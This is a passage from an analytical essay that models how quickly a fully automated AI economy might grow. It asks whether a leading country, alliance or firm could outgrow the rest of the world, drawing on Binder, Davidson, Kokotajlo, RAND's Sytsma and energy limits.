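The return on a single robot suggests much faster growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a robot that replaces a manual worker paid $50,000 a year and earns its owner at least five times that, or $250,000. If the robot costs $100,000 and all its earnings go into more robots, the number of robots doubles in a little over three months. Outside investment could speed this up further, until the market was saturated. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour.

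Both calculations value the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. They also leave out the industries that supply steel, motors, chips and electricity, which have to grow as fast as the number of robots, or robots become scarce and expensive. An investor can therefore recover the price of a robot in six weeks while the economy takes a year or more to double.

### Binder's estimate from industrial data

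The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to include the suppliers. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes his model, in which each production process turns fixed quantities of some goods into fixed quantities of others. The fastest rate at which the whole system can expand is the largest ρ for which some mix of processes produces at least ρ times as much of every good as it uses.

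Suppose that a machine with one tonne of steel can build a second machine in a year, and that a machine in a steel mill makes 1.5 tonnes a year. Looking only at the machine shops would give a doubling time of one year, which is too short because some of the machines have to make steel. If 100 machines are split evenly, the shops use 50 tonnes to build 50 new machines, while the mills make 75 tonnes. The next year there are 150 machines, and the 75 in the shops have exactly the steel they need. The economy grows by 50% a year and doubles every 1.7 years. Moving machines from the mills to the shops would leave the shops short of steel.

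Binder applies this method to the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy itself manufactures, and finds that physical output could double roughly every year. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would not change much, because they make up a small part of total output.

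His other cases are somewhat slower. With construction delays, output doubles in well under two years. If owners reinvest only half the output, it doubles every 20 months, and without fossil fuels the doubling time is closer to two years than one. The current economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. Extra factories would also be of little use without workers to run them. The fastest-growing automated economy makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and few consumer goods.

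The estimate assumes that AI can run all of this. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. He notes that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so better hardware is not essential. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible, but today's evidence comes from robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is far from running a mine or building a chip factory without people. Binder thinks current systems are not close to doing all human cognitive work.

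His use of 2017 production methods probably makes the estimate too slow, because engineers designed those methods around human workers. But the estimate ignores the rising cost of extracting raw materials, which would make it too fast.

Because Binder holds technology fixed, B is zero in his calculation and the doubling time stays at one year. He notes that a two-year head start in such an economy means four times the production. A ratio of 99 to 1 would take a head start of about 6.6 years. Combining his doubling time with B = 0.55 gives dominance in 2.6 years, but this assumes that the automated economy's technology improves as it grows, which his calculation does not. He does expect technology to change within a few doublings but doesn't estimate by how much.

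### The first doubling

Binder's one-year figure applies only once the machines exist. In a separate 71-sector model of the transition, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

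Simple arithmetic explains most of the delay. Suppose the automated sector starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows 3.2% a year.

| Year | Automated sector | Rest of the economy | Total | Current doubling time of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 18 years |
| 3 | 8 | 109 | 117 | 9 years |
| 6 | 64 | 120 | 184 | 2.6 years |
| 9 | 512 | 131 | 643 | 1.2 years |
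| 12 | 4,096 | 145 | 4,241 | 1.0 years |

The total first doubles after 6.3 years, and its growth reaches Davidson's threshold of 30% a year after six years. Past changes between growth modes were also quick for their time, each taking less than one doubling time of the older mode, according to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias.

Total growth speeds up here only because the automated sector's share of the economy rises, and it stops speeding up once that share is close to 100%. Neither sector's growth rate depends on its size. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to the first six years would still give a B above 3, because the growth rate rises about sevenfold while the economy less than doubles. A forecaster who sees total growth speed up during such a transition should check whether the automated sector itself is speeding up before using the figures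 to estimate B.

In the example, a principal could also reach dominance by owning the whole automated sector, if nobody else could build one. It would start with 1% of the economy but grow at a constant rate far above everyone else's, so it would hold 99% of output after just under 14 years, even with B at zero.

### Limits from biology

Some living things copy themselves much faster than any factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which can double in under ten minutes. The paper argues that if robots could replicate as quickly as fruit flies, industry as a whole could expand at a similar pace.

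These examples show that physics allows self-copying systems with doubling times of days or less. But duckweed makes copies of a small plant from light, water and dissolved nutrients, and nobody has designed an industrial system that does anything similar. Duckweed also needs free space and nutrients to keep growing. One gram that kept doubling every two days would outweigh the Earth in about six months. Biology gives a lower bound on the doubling time, but it is too different from existing industry to provide an estimate.

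### Why most economists expect much less

Every expert in the most comprehensive survey on growth to 2100 that Davidson could find thought there was at least a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Their mean forecast was 2.1% a year. Binder mentions a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate, which estimated that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade. That would shorten the doubling time by only about a year.

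The survey is weaker evidence about an automated economy than it seems. Davidson points out that the organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century growth data, did not mention advanced AI, and did not ask about outcomes with a probability below 10%. The experts also rated their own expertise in long-run growth at six out of ten. Binder objects that the Nobel laureate's analysis in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. Such forecasts can be right about the coming decades and still give no information about how fast output would double after full automation.

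Theory also gives reasons to expect slower growth. If new ideas become harder to find, income per person has grown steadily only because the number of researchers has grown exponentially. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that this kind of explanation is correct. If it is, the doubling time would get longer as population growth slows this century, as the United Nations expects, unless AI supplied the missing researchers. In most models that try to account for technological progress, growth also stays exponential only if one parameter has an exact value. Growth heads towards infinity if the value is slightly higher and fades away if it is slightly lower. The steady 2% trend is therefore less reliable over a century than over a decade.

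More practical objections accept that AI could do most work and point to things that would still take time. Binder answers several of them:

- **Tasks that machines cannot do.** If people had to keep doing one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can retrain and move as needed. At one doubling a year, it also gives only about four and a half years before the remaining task becomes a bottleneck.
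- **Energy and materials.** Mining makes up about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it.
- **Regulation.** One country could ban the robots, but its rivals would then gain a much larger industrial base. Binder thinks this temptation would make a permanent worldwide ban very hard to maintain.
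- **Slow adoption.** He expects AI workers to spread more like skilled labourers joining an economy than like cars or trains. At worst, he argues, slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years.

His answer on materials is the least convincing, because an input with a small share of costs can still hold back everything that depends on it. Oil makes up a small part of world output, yet according to the IMF, the war in the Middle East would have cut world growth to 2.5% in 2026 if countries and companies had not drawn down reserves, found other suppliers and reduced demand. An economy that doubled every year would have to double its supply of every essential input each year too, with little time to build up reserves. Evidence on adoption also points against a quick start. The OECD found that fewer than 10% of people use AI at work every day, and that most firms that have adopted it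 have not reorganised their work around it.

A doubling time of one to two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for an economy that has already automated nearly all physical work and reinvests at least half its output. Building up to that point would take several years, and bottlenecks could add more. Without such automation, the estimate is still about 22 years.

### Three clocks

Forecasts of "doubling" can refer to software efficiency, physical capital or total output, and each has its own doubling time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a software feedback loop that needs no new chips, so software efficiency could double many times before anyone built another factory.

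The next table uses the same lead of 1.5 and B = 0.55 with three doubling times. The first doubling time is the median in Forethought's simulation of software progress just after full automation.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time until the leader is ahead by 99 to 1 in that quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 11 days | 4 weeks |
| Physical capital in an automated economy | 1 year | 2 years and 7 months |
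| World output at today's pace | 22 years | 57 years |

If machines take a year to double, the leader would need more than two and a half years to dominate in wealth. Forecasting wealth from the software figure would wrongly give four weeks. The leader would be 99 times ahead in software after four weeks, but if κ, the response of output to software, were 0.5, its output lead would be only about 10 to 1.

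Physical output and wealth can also diverge. Binder measures machines, materials and energy, and does not convert them into GDP because once machines made everything, goods would become extremely cheap and human services expensive by comparison. If people spent half their income on land and on services from other people, a firm that made 99% of all manufactured goods would receive just under half of total income.

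## Deciding whose size and whose savings drive growth

The dates calculated so far depend on the assumption that the larger principal grows faster because its growth responds to its own size. The estimate of 0.55 for B cannot confirm this, since it comes from data on the whole world.

### Splitting the exponent

To separate the two effects of size, write the growth rate of a principal as

growth rate = a × (own size)^b × (total size)^c, with b + c = B

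If every principal doubles in size, each growth rate is multiplied by 2^b × 2^c, or 2^B. The world's history can therefore show the sum of b and c but not the value of each.

The total is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when we compare two principals. The leader grows R^b times as fast as the follower, where R is the lead ratio. If b is 0, the two always grow at the same rate, so the economy can grow explosively while every share stays the same.

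For any positive b, the earlier rule about the follower holds with b in place of B: the difference F^(−b) − L^(−b) never changes. The total size sets only the speed at which both move along their paths. Solving for the leader's size when the ratio reaches R gives

required expansion = ((R^b − 1) / (R0^b − 1))^(1/b)

The next table applies this to the economies of 60 and 40 units. B is 0.55 in every row, and only the split changes.

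| Own-scale exponent b | Shared exponent c | Leader's share after growing 1,000-fold | Growth needed for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 98.9% | 1,060-fold |
| 0.275 | 0.275 | 89% | 70,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 69% | 300 billion-fold |
| 0 | 0.55 | 60% | never |

In all four rows, the blow-up comes after 2.6 to 2.7 of the leader's current doubling times. The third row reaches 99 to 1 at almost the same date as the first, but only because the equation lets the economy grow 300 billion-fold just before the blow-up. Knowing B but not b is therefore enough to calculate when growth would become explosive, but it gives almost no information about who would own the resulting economy.

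### Who keeps the returns

An improvement counts towards b if it raises only its owner's growth and towards c if it raises everyone's. Most improvements contribute to both, in proportions that depend on secrecy, patents, prices and trade.

b matters most when discoveries are kept secret. A company that finds a better way to design chips and uses it only in its own laboratories gains an advantage that grows with its research budget. Once the company publishes the method, or an employee takes it to a rival, it becomes part of the common pool.

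A patent, by contrast, makes the design public but lets the owner charge for its use. The users' output rises too, and the fee determines how much of the gain goes to the owner. Twenty years of protection covers less than one doubling of today's world economy, but it would cover twenty doublings of an economy that doubled every year. Patents could therefore matter much more if growth were fast, provided other countries still enforced them.

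Even when nobody copies anything, prices determine how the gains are split. If several firms sell the same AI service, competition pushes the price towards its cost and buyers keep most of the benefit, whereas a monopolist can keep most of it for itself. In his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson gives the example of American AI systems that instruct German workers on how to build robots with existing German machines. A single American AI company might take most of the gains from this trade, while several competing companies might leave most of them to the German factory owners.

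Trade also lets people in one country own growth in production that happens in another. An American company's factory in Germany adds to German output, and the German government can tax it, but the remaining profit belongs to Americans. Davidson expects most manufacturing after advanced AI to happen outside the United States, because most workers and factories are elsewhere. Forecasts of countries' shares of world output could therefore show a different leader than forecasts of their shares of world wealth.

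The direct test is whether larger principals grow faster after controlling for the size of the whole economy. Larger modern countries do not seem to, as the earlier comparison of growth rates indicated. For an AI developer, two measurements would be more informative than its growth rate: how many months its rivals need to match each new product, and how much profit it still makes on the product after they match it. If both fall as the developer grows, b is small regardless of the returns to research.

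### The need for a majority

Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest starts from closed economies, in which b equals B. Trade is the first of four objections he raises. If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. In the formula, members of a bloc grow at the same rate and keep their shares within it, and the exponent B applies to differences in growth between blocs.

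The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, it would face a bloc three times its size. At B = 0.55, the United States would initially grow at 55% of the other bloc's rate, and its economy would expand only about fourfold before the other bloc reached its blow-up time. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start to win.

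Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to dominate world output. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share rose from 1% to 8%. If the United States raised its output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of its output to theirs would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving it about 73% of the total. The same gain would give China two thirds. Britain's rise is weak support for such a large share, though, because Britain took four centuries, started from a tiny base and never came near half of the world economy.

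Davidson is sceptical that a country with 25% could trade its way to a majority instead, because its share of the world would shrink towards zero if talks failed. That puts it in a poor position to demand more than a proportional part of the gains. He adds that the United States has not traded its way to a majority in the past hundred years.

An alliance might already have a majority. Davidson counts about 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, a lead ratio of only 1.02 over the rest of the world, and the alliance would lose its majority if Australia left. At B = 0.55, it would have to grow about 300,000-fold to reach 99 to 1. The calculation assumes that the countries outside the alliance trade as one bloc, which would be less likely if some of them were enemies.

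### The cost of breaking off trade

Davidson also objects that no country can make everything it needs. The semiconductor industry, for example, relies on work done in different countries, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of this on its own.

He answers that a leader with more than half of output could survive the loss. If output fell threefold everywhere, the leader would keep its majority and still be on track to outgrow the others. It might use its strong position to negotiate terms that avoid the loss, or it could separate its economy gradually, which he thinks is especially plausible. Output would be doubling so quickly that a few weeks of slower growth might seem a minor setback.

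If both blocs shrink threefold, the lead ratio stays the same, but by the formula with B = 0.55, both growth rates fall to 55% of their previous level. A leader with 60% would then take 4.7 of its original doubling times to reach 99 to 1, instead of 2.6. If the economy was doubling every week, the delay is about two weeks, as Davidson's description implies. If it was doubling every year, the delay is about two years, which gives rivals far longer to respond.

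An unequal loss is more dangerous to the leader. If its output falls to a third and its rivals' only to half, blocs of 60 and 40 units both end up with 20. A leader with 60% of output stays ahead only if the factor by which its output falls is less than 1.5 times the factor for its rivals. Whether the leader would lose more than its rivals depends on who controls the scarce inputs. Davidson points out that ASML could wait six months and sell to the follower instead, so it could demand a large part of the value its machines help to create. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and discussed the essay with Davidson, thinks a company with superintelligent AI could buy from ASML's suppliers and build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson expects many months of delay, because ASML built its factories from years of its suppliers' output.

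### Copying and its speed

Technological diffusion is the objection Davidson finds fairly convincing. Followers can copy or buy technology that the leader has to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with computing time, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Developers abroad can also train models on the outputs of an AI system they rent, and take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

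A government that wanted to stop this would have to ban its own companies from making many profitable sales. Those sales would make the country richer but reduce its share of the future world economy, so only a government that cared about that share would ban them. Davidson doubts that the United States would do so against democratic countries, given its values and the competition among its companies. He considers two exceptions: a small group that seizes power, and an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion.

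Kokotajlo disagrees that this would take a large effort. People leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace, he argues, so if one country's AI were making progress 100 times as fast as normal, copying would still take its rivals months or years, and the copied product would be obsolete by then. A six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. He also expects fewer leaks, since the important knowledge would be held by AI systems instead of thousands of employees. He concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

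Davidson replied that spies and hackers probably account for little diffusion compared with selling and publishing. More importantly, he argued, if AI speeds up design 100-fold, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only if both sides have similar AI. In *AI 2027*, when software research is running at 100 times its normal speed, the AI of a project six months behind is still worse than the best human researchers.

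This persuaded Davidson in part. He estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario might give the leader 1,000 times as many automated researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and conceded that the follower could well be too slow to copy the leader's products. But he expects the software explosion to run out of improvements, after which the follower would get equally good AI. The follower could then catch up if factories still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects the software explosion and industrial growth to overlap, which would leave the follower much less time to catch up.

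Under the lag rule, a follower trails the leader by the factor the leader grows in the time copying takes. The disagreement is therefore about how much copying speeds up when growth does. Suppose copying takes ten years. At today's doubling time of 22 years, the leader would be 1.4 times as large as an otherwise equal follower. If output came to double every year and copying still took ten years, the ratio would be about 1,000. If copying sped up as much as growth did, the ratio would stay at 1.4. Kokotajlo's conclusion holds only if copying speeds up much less than invention, which is plausible while one side has far better AI but hard to defend once both have AI that good.

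### The precedent of breaking away

Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to join a breakaway majority if they foresee that it could split again. If 100 people each own an equal part of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on until almost nobody was left.

He thinks the objection could fail in several ways. Members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might help them make binding promises never to split again. He finds it especially convincing that a shared ideology may unite the winners, and that a single country's government can stop its own citizens from breaking away.

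Repeated splits also need an implausible amount of growth. At B = 0.55, a group of 51 has to grow about 86,000-fold to leave the other 49 with 1%. A second split, 26 against 25, needs a similar multiple, bringing the total to nearly eight billion-fold. The later rounds may be physically impossible, so members of the first majority have less to fear than the example suggests. The first split is also less of a threat, because a bare majority needs so much growth to win completely.

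### Adding diffusion to the formula

A fixed delay is one way to model copying. Another is to let the follower grow faster the further behind it is. Let g be the leader's growth rate, and suppose that the follower gets extra growth equal to δ × ln(R). The constant δ measures how fast copying closes the gap. The logarithm of the lead ratio then changes each year by

g × (1 − R^(−b)) − δ × ln(R)

The first term is how much faster the leader grows than the follower because of its own size. The second is how much growth the follower gains by copying the leader. The lead widens when the first term is larger.

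Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, illustrates copying with a δ of 0.14 a year, which gives a half-life of about five years. At that rate, copying alone would cut a 4-to-1 lead to 2 to 1 in five years, and to about 1.4 to 1 in ten. The evidence for such a figure is indirect. Sytsma bases his range on studies of how quickly companies' research loses its value, for which the usual assumption is 15% a year.

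The next table gives the leader's longest doubling time at which each lead still widens, with a half-life of five years.

| Lead ratio | b = 0.55 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 19 months | 5 months |
| 99 | 12 months | 5 months |

At b = 0.55, the leader has to double about every year to keep a 99-to-1 lead. That doubling time is close to Binder's estimate for an automated economy. The limits on doubling time are proportional to the half-life, so if copying took twice as long, the leader could double every two years and keep the same lead. When b is zero, the first term disappears and any amount of diffusion closes the gap.

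The two terms also explain why the timing of a lead matters. Diffusion at this speed barely affects a leader that is 50% ahead and already doubles every year. It reaches 99 to 1 after 2.59 years instead of 2.57, though it has to grow about 2,400-fold instead of 1,060-fold. If the leader instead doubles every 22 years and accelerates with B = b = 0.55, copying would shrink its lead from 50% to about 0.3% over the next fifty years, before growth became fast enough to widen it again. In this calculation, a lead held when growth takes off therefore matters a great deal, but even a large lead today matters little unless growth speeds up soon.

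The calculations so far hold δ constant while growth speeds up, which is Kokotajlo's position. Davidson's position is that δ rises with growth. At b = 0.55, a lead of 1.5 widens only if the half-life of copying is more than two of the leader's doubling times, and the half-life has to be five doubling times to hold a lead of 99 to 1. With a half-life of five years and a doubling time of 22 years, the half-life is less than a quarter of a doubling time. If that ratio stayed the same however fast the economy grew, no lead would ever widen.

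### RAND's "decisive economic advantage"

Sytsma asks when such feedback makes a temporary lead last. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which the economy's own feedbacks make an early lead grow until the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. He distinguishes this from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

His model has a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Taken alone, each gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests, but the gaps also reinforce one another. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. Extra income pays for more hardware, which allows more use.

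When hardware is plentiful, the lead can grow even if both technology and use spread steadily to the follower, provided the product of the two feedbacks exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates. If the gaps in quality and in use each close at 14% a year, the product of the catch-up rates is about 0.02, so two feedbacks of 0.15 a year, whose product is 0.0225, are enough for the lead to grow. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, a related loop runs through income. The leader spends its higher income on more hardware than the follower can afford, and the shortage that slowed the leader at first then protects its position.

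This adds to the scale exponent, so estimating b from AI research alone would miss a lead that grows through use and investment. However, Sytsma's gaps are in income per person, and the model ignores population size. A leader with 100 times the income per person would have 99% of the combined income if the populations were equal, but only 84% if it had 5% of the combined population.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn randomly from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of three months to two years and counted how often it was 100 times as rich per person as the follower after twenty years. This happened in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In about 20% of runs, the gap was on course to close. His summary of the work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years when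 better AI speeds up AI progress directly and about 14.5 years when the lead grows only through use and investment. The fastest cases took about three years.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. He let the rate at which a quality gap changes by itself vary from −0.30 to +0.50 a year, with every value equally likely, so the gap grew on its own in five eighths of the draws. These draws make up 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. To get the upper limit of 0.50, he took Eth and Davidson's estimates of a software explosion and assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. He cites evidence that better algorithms account for roughly 40 to 60% of improvements in frontier AI, which bears on the first assumption but not the second. He describes the feedbacks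 between quality and use as entirely without empirical precedent.

The range is still useful for comparison. With b = 0.55, a one-year doubling time and δ = 0.14, a small gap would at first widen at 0.24 a year, which is in the middle of Sytsma's positive values. At today's growth rate, it would close at about 0.12 a year. Sytsma sets out to reconcile the view that diffusion erodes leads with the view that leads compound, and both could be right at different speeds of growth.

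He also notes that copying might intensify as the gap widens, because a follower far behind has more to copy. A lead would then grow under fewer conditions, and the gap would become very large but finite instead of widening forever. Policy could also change the rates. In the simulations, the follower tried to slow the leader once it was five times as rich, by restricting its hardware, its research and its ability to expand. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-accelerating AI progress, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Intervening earlier worked better. The model leaves out third countries, alliances and trade links, which might help either side.

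### What each principal reinvests

Sytsma assumes that both sides save the same fixed fraction of their income, but real principals save at different rates. A government may spend on pensions or armies, a company may pay dividends, and a wealthy family may consume its income. Taxes have the same effect as consumption unless the money comes back as investment.

If a principal reinvests a fraction σ of its income, its growth rate is proportional to σ × size^b, and the total size again cancels out of any comparison. As with the differences in s considered earlier, the principal growing fastest today, the one with the largest σ × size^b, eventually wins. A principal that consumes part of its income can keep level with a rival that reinvests everything only if it starts (1/σ)^(1/b) times as large.

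| Share of income consumed | b = 1 | b = 0.55 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.69 | 18 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 | 1,024 |
| 80% | 5 | 19 | 9.8 million |

*Starting size needed to keep level with a rival that reinvests everything.*

The columns refer to b, not B, so the right-hand column can apply even to a world economy with B = 0.55 if most of the benefit of size goes to everyone.

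When b is zero, size gives no protection, and who wins depends only on saving. If the leader reinvests everything and grows by a factor of G, a follower that reinvests a fraction σ of its income grows by a factor of G^σ. This holds whether the economy as a whole grows steadily or explosively. If two principals start equal and one consumes half its income, the other reaches 99 to 1 after growing about 9,800-fold. If the spender consumes only 10%, the saver has to grow 99^10-fold, or about 10^20-fold. A small difference in saving therefore determines who wins long before it produces dominance, whereas a large difference can produce dominance even without a scale effect.

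If B is zero and those who reinvest everything double in size every year, these two cases take about 13 and 66 years. Someone who consumed 80% of their income, roughly the share consumed in the present economy, would fall behind by 99 to 1 in a little over eight years.

The ranking can change if saving rates change, and they need not stay fixed. Sytsma mentions that AI could raise saving by making workers anxious about their jobs, or lower it by making people feel rich. A principal that starts to fall behind can also cut its consumption. At b = 0.55, a rival half the leader's size could overtake it by reinvesting all its income if the leader reinvested less than 68% of its own. For a rival a tenth of the leader's size, that threshold falls to 28%. A follower can therefore overtake by saving more only while the lead is small or the leader consumes heavily.

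## Checking whether growth lasts long enough for dominance

The date formula is valid only if the leader keeps growing until it reaches near-total dominance. In the first example, the economy of 60 units had to grow 196-fold. Other combinations of lead and exponent require million-fold or hundred-billion-fold growth, and some of these are physically impossible.

### The required expansion

The previous section's formula gives the growth that a leader needs to reach a lead ratio R:

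required expansion = ((R^b − 1) / (R0^b − 1))^(1/b)

The formula does not include the current doubling time, so an economy that doubles every week has to grow as much as one that doubles every 22 years, and it reaches any limit on its size much sooner. The next table gives three cases with a target of 99 to 1. The last column assumes that world energy use is now 18 terawatts (TW) and that output grows in step with it. One petawatt (PW) is 1,000 TW.

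| Lead ratio | b | Time, in current doubling times | Growth of the leader | Growth of the two together | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 2.57 | 1,060-fold | 640-fold | 12 PW |
| 1.01 | 0.55 | 2.62 | 1.1 million-fold | 560,000-fold | 10,000 PW |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 3 × 10^11-fold | 1.9 × 10^11-fold | 3.4 billion PW |

*B equals b in every row.*

The first two rows differ by 2% in the time to dominance and by about a thousandfold in the required expansion. The size of the lead therefore hardly affects the calculated date but largely determines whether the leader ever reaches dominance. For small leads, halving the lead multiplies the required expansion by 2^(1/b), which is 3.5 at b = 0.55 and 1,024 at b = 0.1.

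### How much energy there is

Energy is a natural constraint to check first because every physical process uses it. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, argues that growth cannot last unless an economy obtains much more energy than it spends on obtaining it. In his model, only manufactured energy sources, such as solar panels, can fuel long-run growth.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on LessWrong, estimates that panels covering all of the world's land would deliver about 6 PW, or 333 times its figure of 18 TW for present use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times present use, or 54 PW. That is nearly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, which IEEE's *Solar energy* puts at 173,000 TW. The panels in the lower estimate convert about a fifth of the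 light they receive, so reaching 54 PW would require both better panels and panels at sea.

The Sun emits about 386 trillion trillion watts, according to UCAR's *Energy from Sun*. That is about two billion times the power that reaches the Earth and 20 trillion times what people now use.

Materials could limit growth before sunlight does. The design in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which includes panels, cables and batteries, would need twice the world's known tin reserves and nine tenths of its copper reserves to supply 1 PW. Iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 TW, though seawater holds more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. These limits are less firm than the limit on sunlight, because they apply to one design and higher prices usually lead to the discovery of more ore.

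### The share at which a ceiling stops the leader

If growth stops early, the lead stops widening. The rule that F^(−b) − L^(−b) stays constant gives the lead ratio after the leader has grown M-fold:

ratio = (1 + (R0^b − 1) × M^b)^(1/b)

Suppose the leader starts 50% ahead with b = 0.55 and both economies draw on the same 6 PW. By the time they use it all, the leader has grown about 545-fold. With M = 545, M^b is 32, the bracket comes to 9.0, and the ratio is 54 to 1, which gives the leader a 98% share. M has to be found by trial and error because the follower also uses some of the 6 PW, but a few attempts are enough.

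| Combined energy use when growth stops | Multiple of present use | Lead 1.5, b = 0.55 | Lead 1.01, b = 0.55 | Lead 1.5, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PW | 56 | 92% | 52% | 65% |
| 6 PW (all land) | 333 | 98% | 56% | 67% |
| 54 PW (Forethought's limit on Earth) | 3,000 | 99.8% | 68% | 71% |
| 173 PW (all sunlight reaching the Earth) | 9,600 | 99.9% | 79% | 73% |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10^13 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

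*Leader's share when growth stops.*

A leader 50% ahead with b = 0.55 comes close to dominance under any of these ceilings. A leader 1% ahead would have to expand beyond Earth to get that close, as would a leader 50% ahead with b = 0.1, which would need almost 1% of the Sun's output.

Real ceilings slow growth gradually. If the slowdown cuts both growth rates by the same proportion, the table still holds, because the ratio of leader to follower depends on how much the leader has grown, not on how long that took. If the leader reaches its limit first, its share will be lower than in the table. Suppose the leader has 60% of output but only a tenth of the world's land, and nobody trades energy. The leader can grow 56-fold before its land is full, which brings its share to 90%. The follower then keeps growing until it fills the other nine tenths and is nine times as large as the leader.

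Output might also grow faster than energy use. In the first case, doubling output per unit of energy would cut the required 12 PW to the 6 PW available on land. The second case would need a 1,700-fold improvement. Heavy industry has little room to become more efficient, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy. Computing has much more room. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient within the present technology, and perhaps a million times or more before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. An energy limit would therefore constrain an economy based on heavy industry much sooner than one based on computation.

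### Ceilings that followers also reach

Sunlight is a shared resource, and whoever takes part of it first can keep that part, but each competitor can reach the limits of technology separately. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world describes a scenario in which the United States has 90% of world output because of its technological lead. Once American technology reached its limits, American growth would stop and other countries would catch up.

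A follower on the same path reaches the ceiling one lag after the leader. With a lead of 1.5, b = 0.55 and a current doubling time of one year, the lag is about eight months, so a leader could hold a 99% share under such a ceiling and lose it within a year.

Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's energy while still ahead. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, a 90% share would stay at 90%. If the first claimant could take nearly everything, a country with 60% might pass 99% without the expansion that the formula requires. Forethought leaves open which is more likely.

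Forethought's research note on physical limits estimates that software could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. That is close to the range of 6 to 16 in Forethought's simulation of a software explosion. About five of the 12 would only make AI training as efficient as a human lifetime's learning, and the other seven are a rough guess at how far training could surpass it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think rapid software progress could plausibly slow after about three orders of magnitude, and they describe another scenario in which it continues for six or more.

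With a lead of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.17, near the middle of the estimates from AI research, these possibilities lead to very different results:

| Software improvement before progress stops | Lead ratio in software | Lead ratio in output if κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 10^6 | 27 | 5.2 |
| 10^12 | 365,000 | 600 |

If software progress slows after a thousandfold gain, the explosion would turn a 50% software lead into an output lead of less than two to one. The follower would then have until the next source of growth arrived to catch up.

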